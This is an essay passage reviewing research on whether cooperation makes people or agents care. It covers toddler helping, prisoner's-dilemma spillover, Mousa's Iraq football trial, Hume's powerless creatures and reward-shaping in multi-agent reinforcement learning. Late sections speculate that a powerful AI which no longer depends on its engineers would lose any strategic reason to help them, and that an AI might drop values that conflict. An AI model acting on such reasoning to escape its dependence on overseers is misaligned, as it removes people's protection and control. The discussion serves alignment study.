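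Children may have evolved to help at a young age for reasons that have little to do with how helping began. Warneken (2015) argues that natural selection favoured early helping because in traditional societies children's help affects how adults get food and other necessities. A child who fetches and carries for her family helps relatives who share her genes. That would explain why children start so young, whether the wish to help first evolved in parents, in hunting partners or in both.

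## Whether making people cooperate makes them care

Cooperation might increase concern for others even if babies feel concern before they start cooperating. To find out, researchers have to decide who cooperates, for example by assigning some people to work together and others to work alone or compete. They can then give everyone a chance to help someone who can't repay them.

Even if the cooperators help more, they may not care more. Suppose an experimenter assigned Ruth to cook with Tom for a month, and she then took a dinner up to the lodger. Cooking for other people might have become a habit. She might have enjoyed Tom's company and hoped to enjoy the lodger's too. She might have learned that people in the building are supposed to look after each other. Or she might have come to care whether the lodger eats. Her other actions would help to show which explanation was right.

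| Explanation | Whom Ruth would help | What else we would expect |
|---|---|---|
| **Habit** | Anyone, in situations like those where helping used to pay | She stops once she thinks it over or finds that it no longer pays |
| **Liking** | Tom, and perhaps people who remind her of him | She looks for chances to spend time with them |
| **Norm-following** | Anyone the norm covers | She criticises or punishes people who don't help |
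| **Care** | Anyone she has come to care about | She does more when the need is greater |

### Feeling for partners and rivals

People seem to feel more for each other while they are cooperating. In *Keep Your Opponents Close*, pairs played a turn-based computer game under four sets of rules, ranging from playing together against the computer to playing directly against each other. They reported more empathy under the two more cooperative sets of rules. The average empathy score was 3.92 under the most cooperative rules and 3.34 under one of the more competitive ones.

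*Cooperative and Competitive Contextual Effects on Social Cognitive and Empathic Neural Responses* describes a similar difference in responses to pain. Empathic people felt more for someone in pain when their task was to help another person than when it was to compete. The person they helped gave them nothing in return, not even feedback. But these people were already empathic, so the cooperative task may have brought out concern they had before the study.

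A warm reaction to a partner can be a reaction to one's own luck. In *Behind the Robot's Smiles and Frowns*, people played games with an android called Einstein, which smiled when they won as its partners and frowned when they won as its rivals. Sensors on the participants' faces showed that they smiled when they won, whichever expression Einstein wore. If the experiment had included only the cooperative game, they would have seemed to be sharing the android's pleasure. People may respond differently to a human partner, but Ben the fisherman's delight at Amos's relief might likewise be delight that the boat is safe.

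None of these experiments tested whether the feeling lasts after the cooperation ends. *The Carry-Over Effect of Competition in Task-Sharing* did look for a lasting effect, but it measured how far people take account of a partner's half of a job while doing their own, not concern for the partner. Their performance changed after they had competed on something else, but not after they had cooperated. The researchers suggest that people may cooperate by default, so telling them to do it changes little.

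If cooperators turn out kinder in an experiment that compares them only with competitors, cooperation may have made them kinder, or competition may have made the others less kind.

### Sharing toys with toddlers

Toddlers have had less time to form habits, so a short experience might affect them more. In *Rethinking natural altruism*, Cortes Barragan and Dweck (2014) compared two ways of playing with an adult. In reciprocal play, the child and adult played together with one set of toys (MindBlog, *Origins of human altruism*, 2014). In parallel play, they played separately with identical sets. One- and two-year-olds helped a lot after reciprocal play but little after parallel play, even though the adult had been friendly in both.

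In a second study in *Rethinking natural altruism*, toddlers who had played reciprocally with one adult later helped a new person. This rules out the possibility that they were only returning the first adult's kindness or had come to like only her. In a similar experiment, older children were twice as likely to help after reciprocal play, according to UCLA's *Stanford psychologists show that altruism is not simply innate* (2014). Cortes Barragan's explanation is that reciprocal play made the children trust the other person.

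The word "reciprocal" may be misleading here. Nobody gives anything up by passing a toy back and forth, so it isn't an exchange of favours like Ruth and Tom's. The two conditions also differed in whether the adult played with the child or left the child to play alone, so children may simply respond better to people who take an interest in them.

An earlier experiment supports this simpler explanation. Warneken and Tomasello (2013), in *The emergence of contingent reciprocity in young children*, varied whether a partner had already helped or shared with children aged two and three. The children helped about as much whether or not the partner had helped them. Three-year-olds shared more with a partner who had shared with them, but two-year-olds did not. If toddlers don't help more after being helped, a sense of owing something can't easily explain why they helped after playing with the toys.

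This fits the idea that children learn to feel for others through joint play better than the idea that they start by trading favours. But it would be surprising if a few minutes of playing with toys could make toddlers care about someone. Toddlers often help strangers without encouragement, so shared play might only put them at ease. Sitting beside an adult who ignores their toys might also make them wary.

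Infants also share without getting anything back during an encounter. In the experiments in *Altruistic food sharing behavior by human infants after a hunger manipulation*, an adult begged for fruit and kept whatever the infants gave him. Of the 23 infants who gave him any, 10 gave him every piece. The researchers acknowledge that the infants may have learned to share from earlier exchanges at home.

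A longer experience of play would better test whether it builds a lasting disposition. In a dissertation, *Reciprocal play fuels the social construction of early altruism*, Cortes Barragan (2016) argues from four further studies that children become more altruistic in various situations when their parents play with them reciprocally. These studies extend the original finding but don't independently replicate it. Parents who play this way may also set an example. *The social transmission of empathy relies on observational reinforcement learning* reports that adults' empathy for someone in pain changed after they watched other people respond to pain with more or less empathy. A child could likewise learn concern by watching a kind playmate, and the game might matter only because it keeps the child close enough to watch.

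### Older children: fair shares and extra effort

*Evolutionary foundations of social identity*, a review, describes an experiment by Hamann and colleagues in which pairs of three-year-olds pulled on an apparatus to get rewards. The children were more likely to divide the rewards equally if they had needed each other's help than if each had worked alone.

Fairness could explain this without care, since a child may think that someone who did half the pulling should get half the rewards. It is harder for fairness to explain a follow-up study, in which children who had already received their own reward kept working until their partner got one too. They had nothing left to gain from the task, so they resemble Daniel in the last round more than Ruth. But they may have felt bound to finish what they had started together, and a child can feel that without caring whether the partner is happy.

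Making music together is another way to get children to cooperate. *Interventions Through Music and Interpersonal Synchrony That Enhance Prosocial Behavior*, a systematic review, includes a study of 108 children aged five and six from a rural town in China. They played "Jingle Bells" on drums or bells for 20 minutes. Playing in coordination made them more helpful and generous, even toward strangers.

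An American programme in the same review had less success. It enrolled 103 children aged four to six and gave some of them two 40-minute music classes a week for five weeks. Their helping did not change significantly. Those who had scored lowest on helping and sharing at the start did improve, but children with low scores often score higher when retested anyway. The comparison group also did group activities, so the study is a better test of music than of cooperation.

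In *Sharing for the common good*, Malin and Sabato (2026) tested whether being included by a group makes children more generous to it. They had 165 children aged 10 to 12 play an online ball game in which some received the ball more often than others. Those who got more throws said they would contribute more to a common pool, even at a personal cost. In a second study of 249 children, those whose classmates included them more also contributed more in a real game.

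Both studies measured what children contributed to the group that had included them. A child might give because she likes the others, or because she expects them to contribute too. Neither study shows whether she would help a child from another class who had no lunch. *The influence of cooperation and competition on preschoolers' prosociality* also warns that different kinds of helpful behaviour are only weakly related in children, so children who begin to share more may not comfort others more.

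### Carrying cooperation into a new game

Adults come to a laboratory with expectations, formed over years, about when cooperation will benefit them. Peysakhovich and Rand (2016), in *Habits of Virtue*, tried to change those expectations in under 20 minutes. They had 96 people play about 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a series of partners. After each round, the chance of another with the same partner was 7/8 in one group and 1/8 in the other. Two cooperators earned 4 units each per round, and two defectors earned 1 each. Someone who defected against a cooperator earned 5 in the first group and 6 in the second, while the cooperator earned nothing.

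The first group had good reason to cooperate. Suppose your partner cooperates until you defect, then never cooperates again. In the first group, defecting would gain you 1 unit now and lose you 3 in every later round, or 21 over the seven more rounds you could expect. In the second group, it would gain you 2 units and lose you only about 0.4 (3 × 1/7), because the expected number of later rounds was 1/7. Most players in the first group learned to cooperate, and most in the second learned to defect.

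Everyone then played anonymous one-shot games, including a dictator game with 100 units to divide. People used to cooperation gave away 22.7% on average, compared with 9.5% for people used to defection, a difference of about 44 cents. The researchers had adjusted the players' starting money so that the cooperators did not have more to give.

These players might have assumed that the recipient was one of the pleasant or unpleasant people they had just met, so Peysakhovich and Rand repeated the experiment online with 237 Americans, who knew that the recipient had not taken part in the first game. Again, those used to cooperation gave more.

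Stagnaro, Arechar and Rand, in *From good institutions to good norms*, used fines instead to get people to cooperate. They put 516 people into groups of three for ten rounds of a shared-fund game much like the heating fund. In some groups, each player faced a 5% to 20% chance of inspection every round, and anyone caught holding money back was fined. Other groups had no inspections. Players contributed about 83% of their money with inspections and 46% without. Everyone then played a dictator game with someone new and a game in which they could pay to punish a selfish stranger. Half played the dictator game first, and the other half played the punishment game first.

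| Dictator game | Given after rewarded or enforced cooperation | Given after the comparison game |
|---|---|---|
| **Peysakhovich and Rand, laboratory** | 22.7% | 9.5% |
| **Peysakhovich and Rand, online** | 27.4% | 16.5% |
| **Stagnaro and colleagues, everyone** | 32.4% | 25.3% |
| **Stagnaro and colleagues, dictator game first** | 36.8% | 25.2% |
| **Stagnaro and colleagues, punishment game first** | 28.1% | 25.5% |

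The difference in the last row is too small to be statistically reliable. One other game may therefore be enough to weaken the effect, although the difference between the two orders wasn't statistically reliable either.

In every row, the comparison group had just played a game that rewarded selfishness. No group went straight to the dictator game, so the experiments can't show whether cooperation made people more generous or the other game made them less generous. Peysakhovich and Rand expect Americans to behave in ordinary life much as their cooperative group did. If they are right, most of the difference between the groups came from people learning to be selfish.

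Benefiting from someone's kindness doesn't seem to be enough to make people more cooperative or generous. Capraro and Marcelletti (2014), in *Do good actions inspire good actions in others?*, gave some players money that came from another person's good deed and others money from the experimenters. In four comparisons involving 572 people, the good deed never significantly increased cooperation or giving. So if cooperative games do make people more generous, taking part in the cooperation themselves probably matters.

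### Habit or something more

Peysakhovich and Rand think people develop rules of thumb for dealing with others and then apply them even where they no longer help. To test this, they gave the players three questions, each with an obvious but wrong answer. The earlier game strongly affected the 65 people who got at least one wrong, but its effect on the 31 who got them all right was small and unreliable.

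If the cooperative game had made people care about strangers, thinking carefully shouldn't have removed the effect. Daniel knows that the lodger can't repay him. This result favours habit over care as the explanation, but 31 people is a small group, and people who are good at trick questions may also differ from others in other ways.

In a second experiment, with 122 people, Peysakhovich and Rand let players pay to reduce the earnings of someone who had been selfish toward a third person. Players who were used to cooperating punished selfishness more, which a habit of giving doesn't explain. They also agreed more often that most people can be trusted. Peysakhovich and Rand conclude that these players had adopted cooperation as a norm.

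Stagnaro and colleagues disagree, because their own players did not punish significantly more after playing with inspections. Punishment increased only when the dictator game came first, and the increase in giving could account for it. They argue that players learned to contribute under inspections but got no practice in punishing. This could also explain the earlier result, because players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma have to deal with defectors themselves, usually by refusing to cooperate, and so might also form a habit of retaliating.

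But norms may have mattered in the fines experiment too. Holding back one point gained a player 0.5 or 0.6 points, depending on the version. Even with the most frequent inspections, the expected fine was only 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 points, so a purely selfish player would have kept everything. Yet a 5% chance of inspection worked about as well as a 20% chance. The inspections may have worked mostly by showing players what they were supposed to do, or by making them confident that others would contribute.

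Players can quickly lose whatever they learn in these games. Peysakhovich and Rand cite two studies in which people first played under rules that supported cooperation and then under rules that didn't. After the change, cooperation soon fell to a very low level. We would expect some decline if players were cooperating out of habit, because habits fade when they stop being rewarded. Care could also fade if partners kept defecting, but in Batson and Ahmad's experiment, empathy led some of the women to cooperate with a partner they knew had defected.

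Other attempts to produce spillover have failed or backfired. Among the studies that Peysakhovich and Rand list, Bohnet and Huck (2004) found that people who had played repeatedly with the same partner were no more trusting or trustworthy in a later one-shot game than people who had played with strangers. The study also found some evidence that a reputation system made people less trusting afterwards. Cooper and Stockman (2011) found only small effects that soon disappeared. The clearest lasting change was harmful. Herz and Taubinsky (2013) found that people who had traded in a highly competitive market cared less about fairness later.

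Incentives can also weaken the motives they are supposed to encourage. Stagnaro and colleagues mention an Israeli daycare centre that began fining parents who picked up their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they now thought they were paying for the extra time. If Ruth's landlord fined her whenever she failed to cook for Tom, she might cook more often but come to think of dinner as a way to avoid the fine.

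Outside the laboratory, the link between institutions and generosity looks weak. In two surveys of 707 and 1,705 Americans, Stagnaro and colleagues found that people with more confidence in the police and courts gave slightly more in a dictator game. But confidence explained less than 1% of the variation in giving, and generous people may simply trust institutions more.

Like other money games, these are a poor test of compassion because nobody in them was suffering. In a better test, players would be told that one recipient urgently needed the money and another was comfortable. People acting out of habit would give about the same amount to both, while people who cared would give more to the first. People following a norm of helping the needy might do that too, so it would also be worth checking whether players would help secretly and in ways nobody had taught them.

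### Mixed football teams in Iraq

A field trial can test whether months of real cooperation do more than a short game. Mousa (2020), in *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, worked with amateur Christian footballers whom the Islamic State had driven from their homes. Many Christians believed their Muslim neighbours had been complicit.

Mousa recruited 42 Christian teams in two cities for a two-month league and randomly assigned each team either three Muslim players or three more Christians. The Muslim players were of similar ability and had also fled the Islamic State. The analysis covered between 183 and 459 of the Christian players, depending on the outcome measured.

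| What Mousa measured | Effect of having Muslim teammates |
|---|---|
| Willing to join a mixed team next season | 13 percentage points higher |
| Voted for a Muslim on another team to win a sportsmanship award | 26 points higher |
| Trained with Muslims six months later | 49 points higher |
| Attended a mixed dinner and dance | No detectable effect |
| Used a restaurant voucher in mostly Muslim Mosul | No detectable effect |
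| Gave a $1 survey payment to a neutral charity and not a Christian one | No detectable effect |

The players also became more likely to see Iraq's ethnic and religious divisions as arbitrary. But they were no more comfortable having Muslim neighbours and no less likely to blame Muslim civilians for what Christians had suffered.

Liking explains the effects on the field fairly well. Players made friends and wanted to keep playing with them. 15% of the mixed teams went on to recruit Muslims from other teams or from the neighbourhood, so teams didn't stay together only out of inertia. Norms may have contributed to the vote, because the organisers had told everyone that the league was meant to build community, and players gave up nothing by voting for a Muslim.

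Mousa suggests that effects outside football were harder to find partly because the acts measured there required more effort. Mosul was a 40-minute drive away, and for a Christian the trip could be frightening. Effort can't explain the charity result, though, because both choices cost a dollar. But giving to one's church isn't a sign of hostility to Muslims, so that measure could have missed a change in how players felt.

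Every team in the trial trained and played together for two months, and the teams differed only in whether some of the teammates were Muslim, so the trial also didn't compare cooperation with no cooperation. It shows that whom people cooperate with affects whom they accept, but not whether Christians on mixed teams came to care about their new teammates' welfare. That would have needed a different measure, such as whether they helped a teammate who was injured or had lost his job.

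One exploratory result better fits the theory that people learn to care by succeeding together. Players on mixed teams that reached the final behaved better towards Muslim strangers as well. Winning with an all-Christian team made little difference, so a good mood after winning doesn't fully explain the result. We would expect this pattern if shared victories taught players to feel for their Muslim teammates and the feeling spread to other Muslims. But few teams reach a final, and Mousa didn't decide which ones would. Teams whose members already got on well may have played better because of it.

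## Whether care that begins in cooperation reaches those who cannot return it

Mousa's Christian footballers could gain from Muslim teammates who passed, defended and scored, but many people and animals who suffer have nothing to offer. The lodger upstairs will leave town before she can return a favour, and a hen can neither return one nor punish its owner for cruelty. If people learn to care by cooperating, or evolved to care because cooperation was useful, their concern has to spread beyond useful partners to reach those who cannot help in return.

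### Hume's powerless creatures

In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us regret mistreating them. Hume thought that "the laws of humanity" would oblige us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they could have no rights or property. They would have to hand over whatever we wanted, and only our compassion and kindness would restrain us.

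This follows from Hume's view that rules of justice exist because they are useful. People wouldn't bother to divide things into mine and yours if everything were as plentiful as air, and people starving in a besieged city would take food wherever they found it. The rules are useful between these extremes, where people can gain by respecting each other's property. A group that can take what it likes from another without any risk gains nothing by holding back. The philosopher Annette Baier explains in *Hume on Resentment* that true society for Hume includes only those who are roughly equal, and that their interests shape the conventions that create duties of justice.

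Hume also described the rules of justice as starting within a family, extending to several families when they unite, and extending again when separate societies begin to deal with each other for mutual advantage. At each stage, the rules have no force beyond the people who benefit from them. On his account, cooperation widens justice but doesn't produce the compassion that would protect the weak creatures. That compassion comes from a separate part of human nature and doesn't depend on getting anything back.

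Hume thought animals were plainly in the position of these creatures. He also thought Europeans were so much more powerful than the Indians they conquered that they were tempted to see them in the same way, and abandoned justice and even humanity in their treatment of them. In many nations, he wrote, men had reduced women to something like slavery, though he thought women could usually win a share of society's rights through charm and skill. The conquest of the Indians is an awkward example for him, because compassion failed when nothing else was left to protect them.

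Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, notes that Martha Nussbaum criticises theories of justice like Hume's and Rawls's, arguing that Hume's criteria exclude people with physical and mental disabilities, as well as women and animals. Someone too disabled to contribute would have to rely on kindness for things that others could claim as a right. Simon Hope replies that Hume was writing about another species, and that human beings depend on one another too much for such an imbalance to arise among them. That may be true of large groups, but mutual dependence gives little protection to a severely disabled stranger on whom nobody in particular depends.

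Zagorac thinks compassion alone is too weak a safeguard. Hume believed that people could feel for almost anyone, including strangers and characters in plays, but expected them to act mostly for those close to them. Apart from a few duties, such as those of parents and the rich, helping is admirable but not required. Compassion of this kind also gives way when the interests of the weak conflict with our own. A woman who keeps hens may give them clean straw and room to scratch, and still kill them for food.

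### Why concern may stop at the edge of the group

Hume expected trade to extend justice across borders, but war could have made people care less about outsiders. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, Choi and Bowles (2007) used a computer simulation to ask whether generosity towards one's own group and hostility towards outsiders could have evolved together. They call this hostility parochialism and describe people without it as tolerant.

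The simulation has 20 groups of 26 members per generation. Each altruist gives up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which the whole group shares. Her own share is less than 0.001, so she loses about 0.009 by contributing. When two groups meet peacefully, each tolerant person gains 0.001 from every tolerant person in the other group. If 85% of the other group is tolerant, each type gains or loses as follows, compared with someone who is neither altruistic nor tolerant.

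| | Tolerant | Parochial |
|---|---|---|
| **Altruist** | +0.013 | −0.009 |
| **Not an altruist** | +0.022 | 0 |

In peacetime, tolerant people who contribute nothing do best and parochial altruists do worst, but war changes this. The more parochial people there are, the more often meetings turn hostile, and a hostile meeting is more likely to become a war if one group has many more fighters than the other. Only parochial altruists fight, because the others are not hostile or not willing to die for their group. In a war, 14% of the fighters on both sides die. The side with more fighters is more likely to win, and the winners' offspring replace the dead on both sides. An individual parochial altruist would still leave more descendants as another type, but groups with many parochial altruists tend to replace groups with few.

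Neither altruism nor hostility to outsiders could have spread alone. Altruists who don't fight lose out to the people who live off their contributions, while hostile people who won't risk their lives miss the benefits of trade and win no wars. The simulated populations spent most of their time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 4% of people were parochial altruists and 24% of meetings between groups were hostile. In the warlike state, about two-thirds of people were parochial altruists and about three-quarters of meetings were hostile. A population could switch from peace to war in under 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

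The model describes biological altruism and doesn't specify what the fighters want. But if natural selection favoured care for group members because it helped to win wars, people might easily come to care about their own group and hate outsiders. Choi and Bowles cite an experiment in Papua New Guinea that fits this pattern. People gave more to members of their own language group, and they punished someone who had been ungenerous to one of those members more harshly if that person was an outsider.

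Concern of this kind covers different people from concern based on a stake in someone. A hunter has no stake in a companion who can never hunt again, but altruists in the simulation contribute to a fund that benefits everyone in the group, useful or not. The household would give the lodger her dinner as long as it counted her as one of its own, but it might even be pleased by her broken leg if it counted her as a member of a rival household.

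Nobody has found genes like the ones Choi and Bowles simulated, so they claim only that such a predisposition could have evolved. The simulation didn't need an implausible amount of war. In its warlike state, war killed 3.6% of people each generation, less than a third of one estimate for early humans. But larger groups and more migration weakened the effect by making groups more alike, so people might have become less parochial if those conditions lasted long enough.

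### Did larger societies make people more compassionate?

Researchers have tested two parts of Worley's claim that farming prepared people for universal compassion. One is that people who have more dealings with strangers treat them better. The other is that religions with a universal message arose where cooperation had grown.

Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues (2010), in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, tested the first part with 2,148 people in 15 populations, from Hadza foragers in Tanzania to wage earners in Missouri. Players divided a day's local wage with an anonymous person in three games. One was the dictator game, in another the recipient could reject the division and leave both with nothing, and in the third an onlooker could pay to punish the divider. The researchers measured each community's involvement in markets by the share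 of calories that households bought instead of growing, hunting or fishing.

Average offers in the dictator game ranged from 26% to 47% of the money, and market involvement accounted for 52% of the variation between populations. The researchers estimate that people in a community that buys all its food and follows Islam or Christianity would offer about 23 percentage points more in this game than people in a community that buys none and follows a local religion. The predicted differences in the other two games are 20 and 11 points.

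The link with markets held after the researchers controlled for income, wealth, education and several other differences, but it is still a correlation. People who already dealt fairly with strangers may have found it easier to trade with them. Henrich and colleagues suggest that markets and norms of fairness developed together and helped each other spread. Two populations in New Guinea also made fairly high offers, though they bought little of their food. The evidence on religion is weaker, because few people in the sample followed a local religion and the apparent effect on offers disappeared once the researchers controlled for differences between continents.

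Like other money games, these measured fairness, not compassion. Years of haggling could teach a trader that an even split is the proper way to treat strangers without making her care about them. The same study found that people in larger communities were more willing to punish low offers. Such punishment is a good way to enforce a norm, but it doesn't require sympathy for the person short-changed.

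The results count against the big mistake hypothesis, which says people are kind to strangers because they misapply instincts that evolved in small groups. If it were right, people who still live in small communities should do the same. But those with little involvement in markets offered strangers less. Concern for partners doesn't seem to spread to strangers by itself, at least when sharing money. People may have to learn norms of treating strangers well.

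The second part of Worley's claim concerns the Axial Age, a period in the first millennium BCE when several influential religions and philosophies appeared. In *Increased affluence explains the emergence of ascetic wisdoms and moralizing religions*, Baumard, Hyafil and colleagues (2015) note that similar movements, including Buddhism, Daoism and Stoicism, emerged in China, India and the eastern Mediterranean between about 500 and 300 BCE. They conclude that growing wealth explains the timing, and that political complexity and population size do not. They measured wealth by estimating how much energy each person had available per day.

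This is a problem for the idea that the sheer number of people cooperating led to compassion. But cooperation is still part of Baumard's explanation. According to *Material security, life history, and moralistic religions*, people who felt secure could stop grabbing what they could and invest in long-term exchanges with others. Doctrines that praised self-control then suited their new priorities. On this account, wealth made cooperation more worthwhile, and cooperation made people more receptive to the new teachings, though how this happened remains unclear.

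Others doubt that wealth was the cause. Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, objects that Baumard and colleagues treated the change as something a region either had or lacked, when it had many parts and was not confined to two centuries and three places. He also considers the energy estimates shaky for the period that matters most. In Scientific American's *Did Affluence Spur the Rise of Modern Religions?*, the biologist Bernard Crespi suggests the reverse, that religion may make people cooperate more and so become richer. *Why did doctrinal religions first appear in the Northern Subtropical Zone?* describes a study by Botero and colleagues of nearly 600 societies, in which belief in religiously backed moral codes was more common where resources were scarce and the climate was unstable. Such belief was also more common in complex societies, which fits Worley's view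 better than Baumard's, though such codes don't necessarily require people to love strangers.

Crespi's suggestion resembles the psychologist Ara Norenzayan's theory, which *Religion and Morality* summarises. Cheats are harder to notice in a city than in a village. Norenzayan and colleagues argue that belief in gods who watch and punish people solved this problem and helped large societies to grow. If they are right, religion was a cause of large-scale cooperation and not only a result of it. The theory also makes much religious kindness look strategic, because a believer who feeds the lodger because a god is watching has the same kind of motive as Ruth has when she feeds the lodger in front of the neighbours.

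Some histories contradict the story of growing compassion. In *Creating a Compassionate World*, Gilbert (2021) argues that hunter-gatherers in small, mobile groups shared what they had and shamed anyone who tried to take more. He argues that farming then gave people stores of food worth seizing, groups grew, and aggressive men took control of the wealth, which led to thousands of years of war, slavery and exploitation. *Seshat History of the Axial Age* likewise describes extreme coercion overriding many people's moral intuitions as societies grew more complex. If so, the universal religions may have been partly a response to the suffering that large societies caused.

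Gilbert's account is still compatible with Henrich's results. Foragers may share generously with companions and offer little to an anonymous stranger, while city dwellers may treat strangers fairly in the market and keep slaves at home. A master and his slave belong to the same economy, but they don't cooperate in the sense of benefiting each other. The growth of societies brought more trade between people who could refuse a bad bargain, and more power over people who couldn't. Hume's theory would lead us to expect this, since trade would extend justice among rough equals, while the treatment of everyone else would depend on the compassion of the powerful.

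### From partners to everyone who suffers

Care that begins with partners might still spread further if people reason about it. Daniel wants Tom's leg to heal because it hurts Tom, and the lodger's injury hurts her just as much. If pain is his reason for helping Tom, he has the same reason to help her, even though she can't mend his roof. The argument doesn't work on Ruth, who would say that she feeds Tom because of the roof. It works only on people who already care about someone for that person's own sake, so cooperation could help by producing the first few cases of such care.

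But Daniel could accept the argument and still stay at home. Zagorac finds this gap in Hume's own account, where people's sympathies extend much further than their actions. Daniel might also reply that he helps Tom because Tom is his friend, just as a man can love his wife without having to love other people's wives. And if he did feel inconsistent, he could resolve the inconsistency by caring less about Tom. Soares worries that an AI might do the same if it noticed a conflict among its values.

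Teaching could close part of the gap. Choi and Bowles say there is ample evidence that deliberate teaching can redirect or even override people's parochialism, and the compassion courses that Böckler and colleagues studied made adults more generous without training them to cooperate. Cooperation may have made such teaching possible on a large scale, since a monk who spends his life teaching compassion needs other people to grow his food, but that is a much smaller contribution than creating the compassion itself. Teaching can also narrow people's concern. Schools can teach children to despise foreigners as well as to pity them, and the people with the most power over the weak often have the most say in what schools teach.

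A third possibility is that care spreads through resemblance, without much thought. Ben the fisherman learned to take pleasure in Amos's relief, and might respond in the same way to relief on a stranger's face. But this would leave out those who least resemble a partner. A fish on a hook doesn't frown or cry out, so what Ben learned from Amos may not make him feel for it. He may also have learned from competitors to enjoy seeing a worried face. A response that evolved for the care of infants can more easily extend to those unlike a partner, because helplessness itself can trigger it. Batson's participants had presumably worked with many more students than puppies, yet the injured puppy moved them more than the injured student did.

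### When the other side no longer needs us

People are used to being the powerful side in Hume's example. Zagorac mentions the philosopher Brian Barry's remark that humans could be the weak side if we met a species with advanced technology. Worley's argument about AI raises the same possibility, because a highly capable AI would not need people's help as humans do.

Under Roberts's condition, a helper gains from helping a partner only if the helper has enough of a stake in him. Suppose an AI depends on engineers to keep its power supply running. It then has a reason to keep them alive and well even if it cares nothing for them. If it learns to run the power supply alone, its stake in them falls to zero, and it no longer gains from helping them, however much good the help would do them. Reciprocity gives it no reason to help either if the engineers have nothing left to offer. As with Ruth's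 dinners, the engineers could learn little about what happens next from a long record of perfect cooperation.

Baier's reading of Hume gives the weaker side some hope, because who belongs to Hume's society can change. According to Zagorac, if the weak found a way to resist or to make their resentment felt, they could press for rules that protected them. People who kept some lasting leverage over a powerful AI might continue to give it reason to treat them fairly. But this would only preserve the conditions for strategic cooperation, and people would lose that protection if they lost their leverage.

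An AI that cared about people would have a reason to help them that doesn't depend on how much power they have, but it might not help them in the way they wanted. Zagorac discusses an example by the philosopher Michael Ridge, in which travellers with advanced technology find a planet about to suffer an ecological disaster. The travellers can move the inhabitants to another planet where they would live just as well, but the inhabitants refuse to go, so the travellers move them by force, for their own good. The inhabitants survive because the travellers care about them, but because they are too weak to resist, they have no say in how they are saved.

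## Whether artificial agents trained to cooperate come to care

If people ever lost their leverage over a powerful AI, it would matter a great deal whether years of cooperating with them had taught the AI to care about them. Researchers can study this on a small scale by training artificial agents together and controlling exactly what each agent gains by helping. Most of these experiments use social dilemmas, games like the prisoner's dilemma where each player gains by being selfish but all end up worse off if everyone is selfish. An agent starts by acting more or less at random and settles on a strategy through reinforcement learning over thousands of games.

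The way artificial agents are rewarded affects what an experiment can show about whether cooperation leads to care. Designers can include a partner's reward in the agent's own, so that it gains whenever the partner does. They can let a process like natural selection set how much weight agents give to others. Or they can reward each agent only for its own results and see whether it cooperates because doing so increases its reward. In the first case, the regard for others was there before any cooperation, so cooperation can't have produced it. The other two are better tests of whether care can grow out of working together.

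### Writing regard for others into the reward

The simplest way to write in regard for others is to train the agent on

R = own reward + w × the others' total reward,

where w is the weight it gives to them. Suppose five agents pick apples beside a polluted river. An agent that stops to clean the river picks two fewer apples, but each of the other four can then pick one more. Cleaning changes its R by 4w − 2. That is −2 if w is 0, −1 if w is a quarter and +1 if w is three quarters, so the agent learns to clean only if w is more than a half.

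This is a simplified version of Cleanup, one of two games in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018), which tested a different addition to the reward. In the other game, Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and a patch picked bare never recovers. In both games, agents could fine each other, which took 50 points from the target and one from the agent imposing the fine. Agents rewarded only for their own apples failed to cooperate in either game.

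Hughes and colleagues added two penalties, which they compare to guilt and envy. With two players, the agent's reward becomes

own − β × (own − other) when it is ahead, and

own − α × (other − own) when it is behind.

In Cleanup, guilt (β) solved the problem. Two of the five agents regularly cleaned the river, and the group did well. In Harvest, envy (α) worked better, because even one envious agent could stop the others from overpicking by fining them, though the group lost a lot in fines. Guilty agents were easy to exploit, so guilt worked only when most of the group had it.

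Unlike selfish agents, guilty agents also gave away apples in a version of the dictator game, where giving could only lower their own score. Guilt was part of their reward, so they were still doing what the designers had rewarded, even though their giving looks like Daniel's last round. Envious agents removed a richer player's apples even though they gained none themselves.

Guilt of this kind is also closer to fairness than to compassion. Suppose an agent has 10 apples and its partner has 2, and the agent can give up 1 to get the partner 3 more. Helping shrinks the gap from 8 to 4, so the agent helps if β is more than a quarter. If both have only 2 apples, helping would leave the agent with 1 and the partner with 5, so it refuses, however hungry the partner is.

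Later researchers tried other ways to build in a reason to help. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021) trained a helper to give another agent more choices, which let it help without knowing what the other agent wanted. In three environments, it did as well as helpers trained with supervision, and sometimes better. A helper trained this way would have less reason to lock up the agent it looks after than a helper trained only to keep that agent alive.

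In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024), the share of its reward that an agent gives away depends on the partner. The agent estimates how much better off the partner's latest move has made it, compared with what it expected from that partner, and gives away a matching share. Suppose there are two players, and the partner's possible moves would leave the agent with 0 to 8 points. If the agent expected 4 points and the partner's move is worth 6, it gives away (6 − 4)/8, or a quarter, of its reward.

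Kong and colleagues call this a model of empathy, but it works more like gratitude. It protects the agent from exploitation. However, the lodger upstairs cannot make the agent better off than it expected, so the agent would give her nothing.

### Sharing a partner's hunger

In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) gave each agent an energy level that it needs to keep near a set point. The agent's drive, D, measures how far its energy is from that point, and the agent earns reward when D falls.

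The simplest experiment imitates one on capuchin monkeys. One agent, the Possessor, has food, and the other, the Partner, can't reach it. At each step, the Possessor either eats food or passes it to the Partner. An agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low energy at each step unless it is fed, and the episode ends if either agent stays low for ten steps. The researchers compared four kinds of Possessor.

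| What affected the Possessor | What it learned to do |
|---|---|
| **Its own energy only** | Rarely passed food |
| **Its own energy, with a view of the Partner's** | Rarely passed food |
| **Half of the Partner's drive added to its own** | Passed food often, whether or not the Partner needed it |
| **Half of the Partner's drive, with a view of its energy** | Passed food mostly when the Partner needed it |

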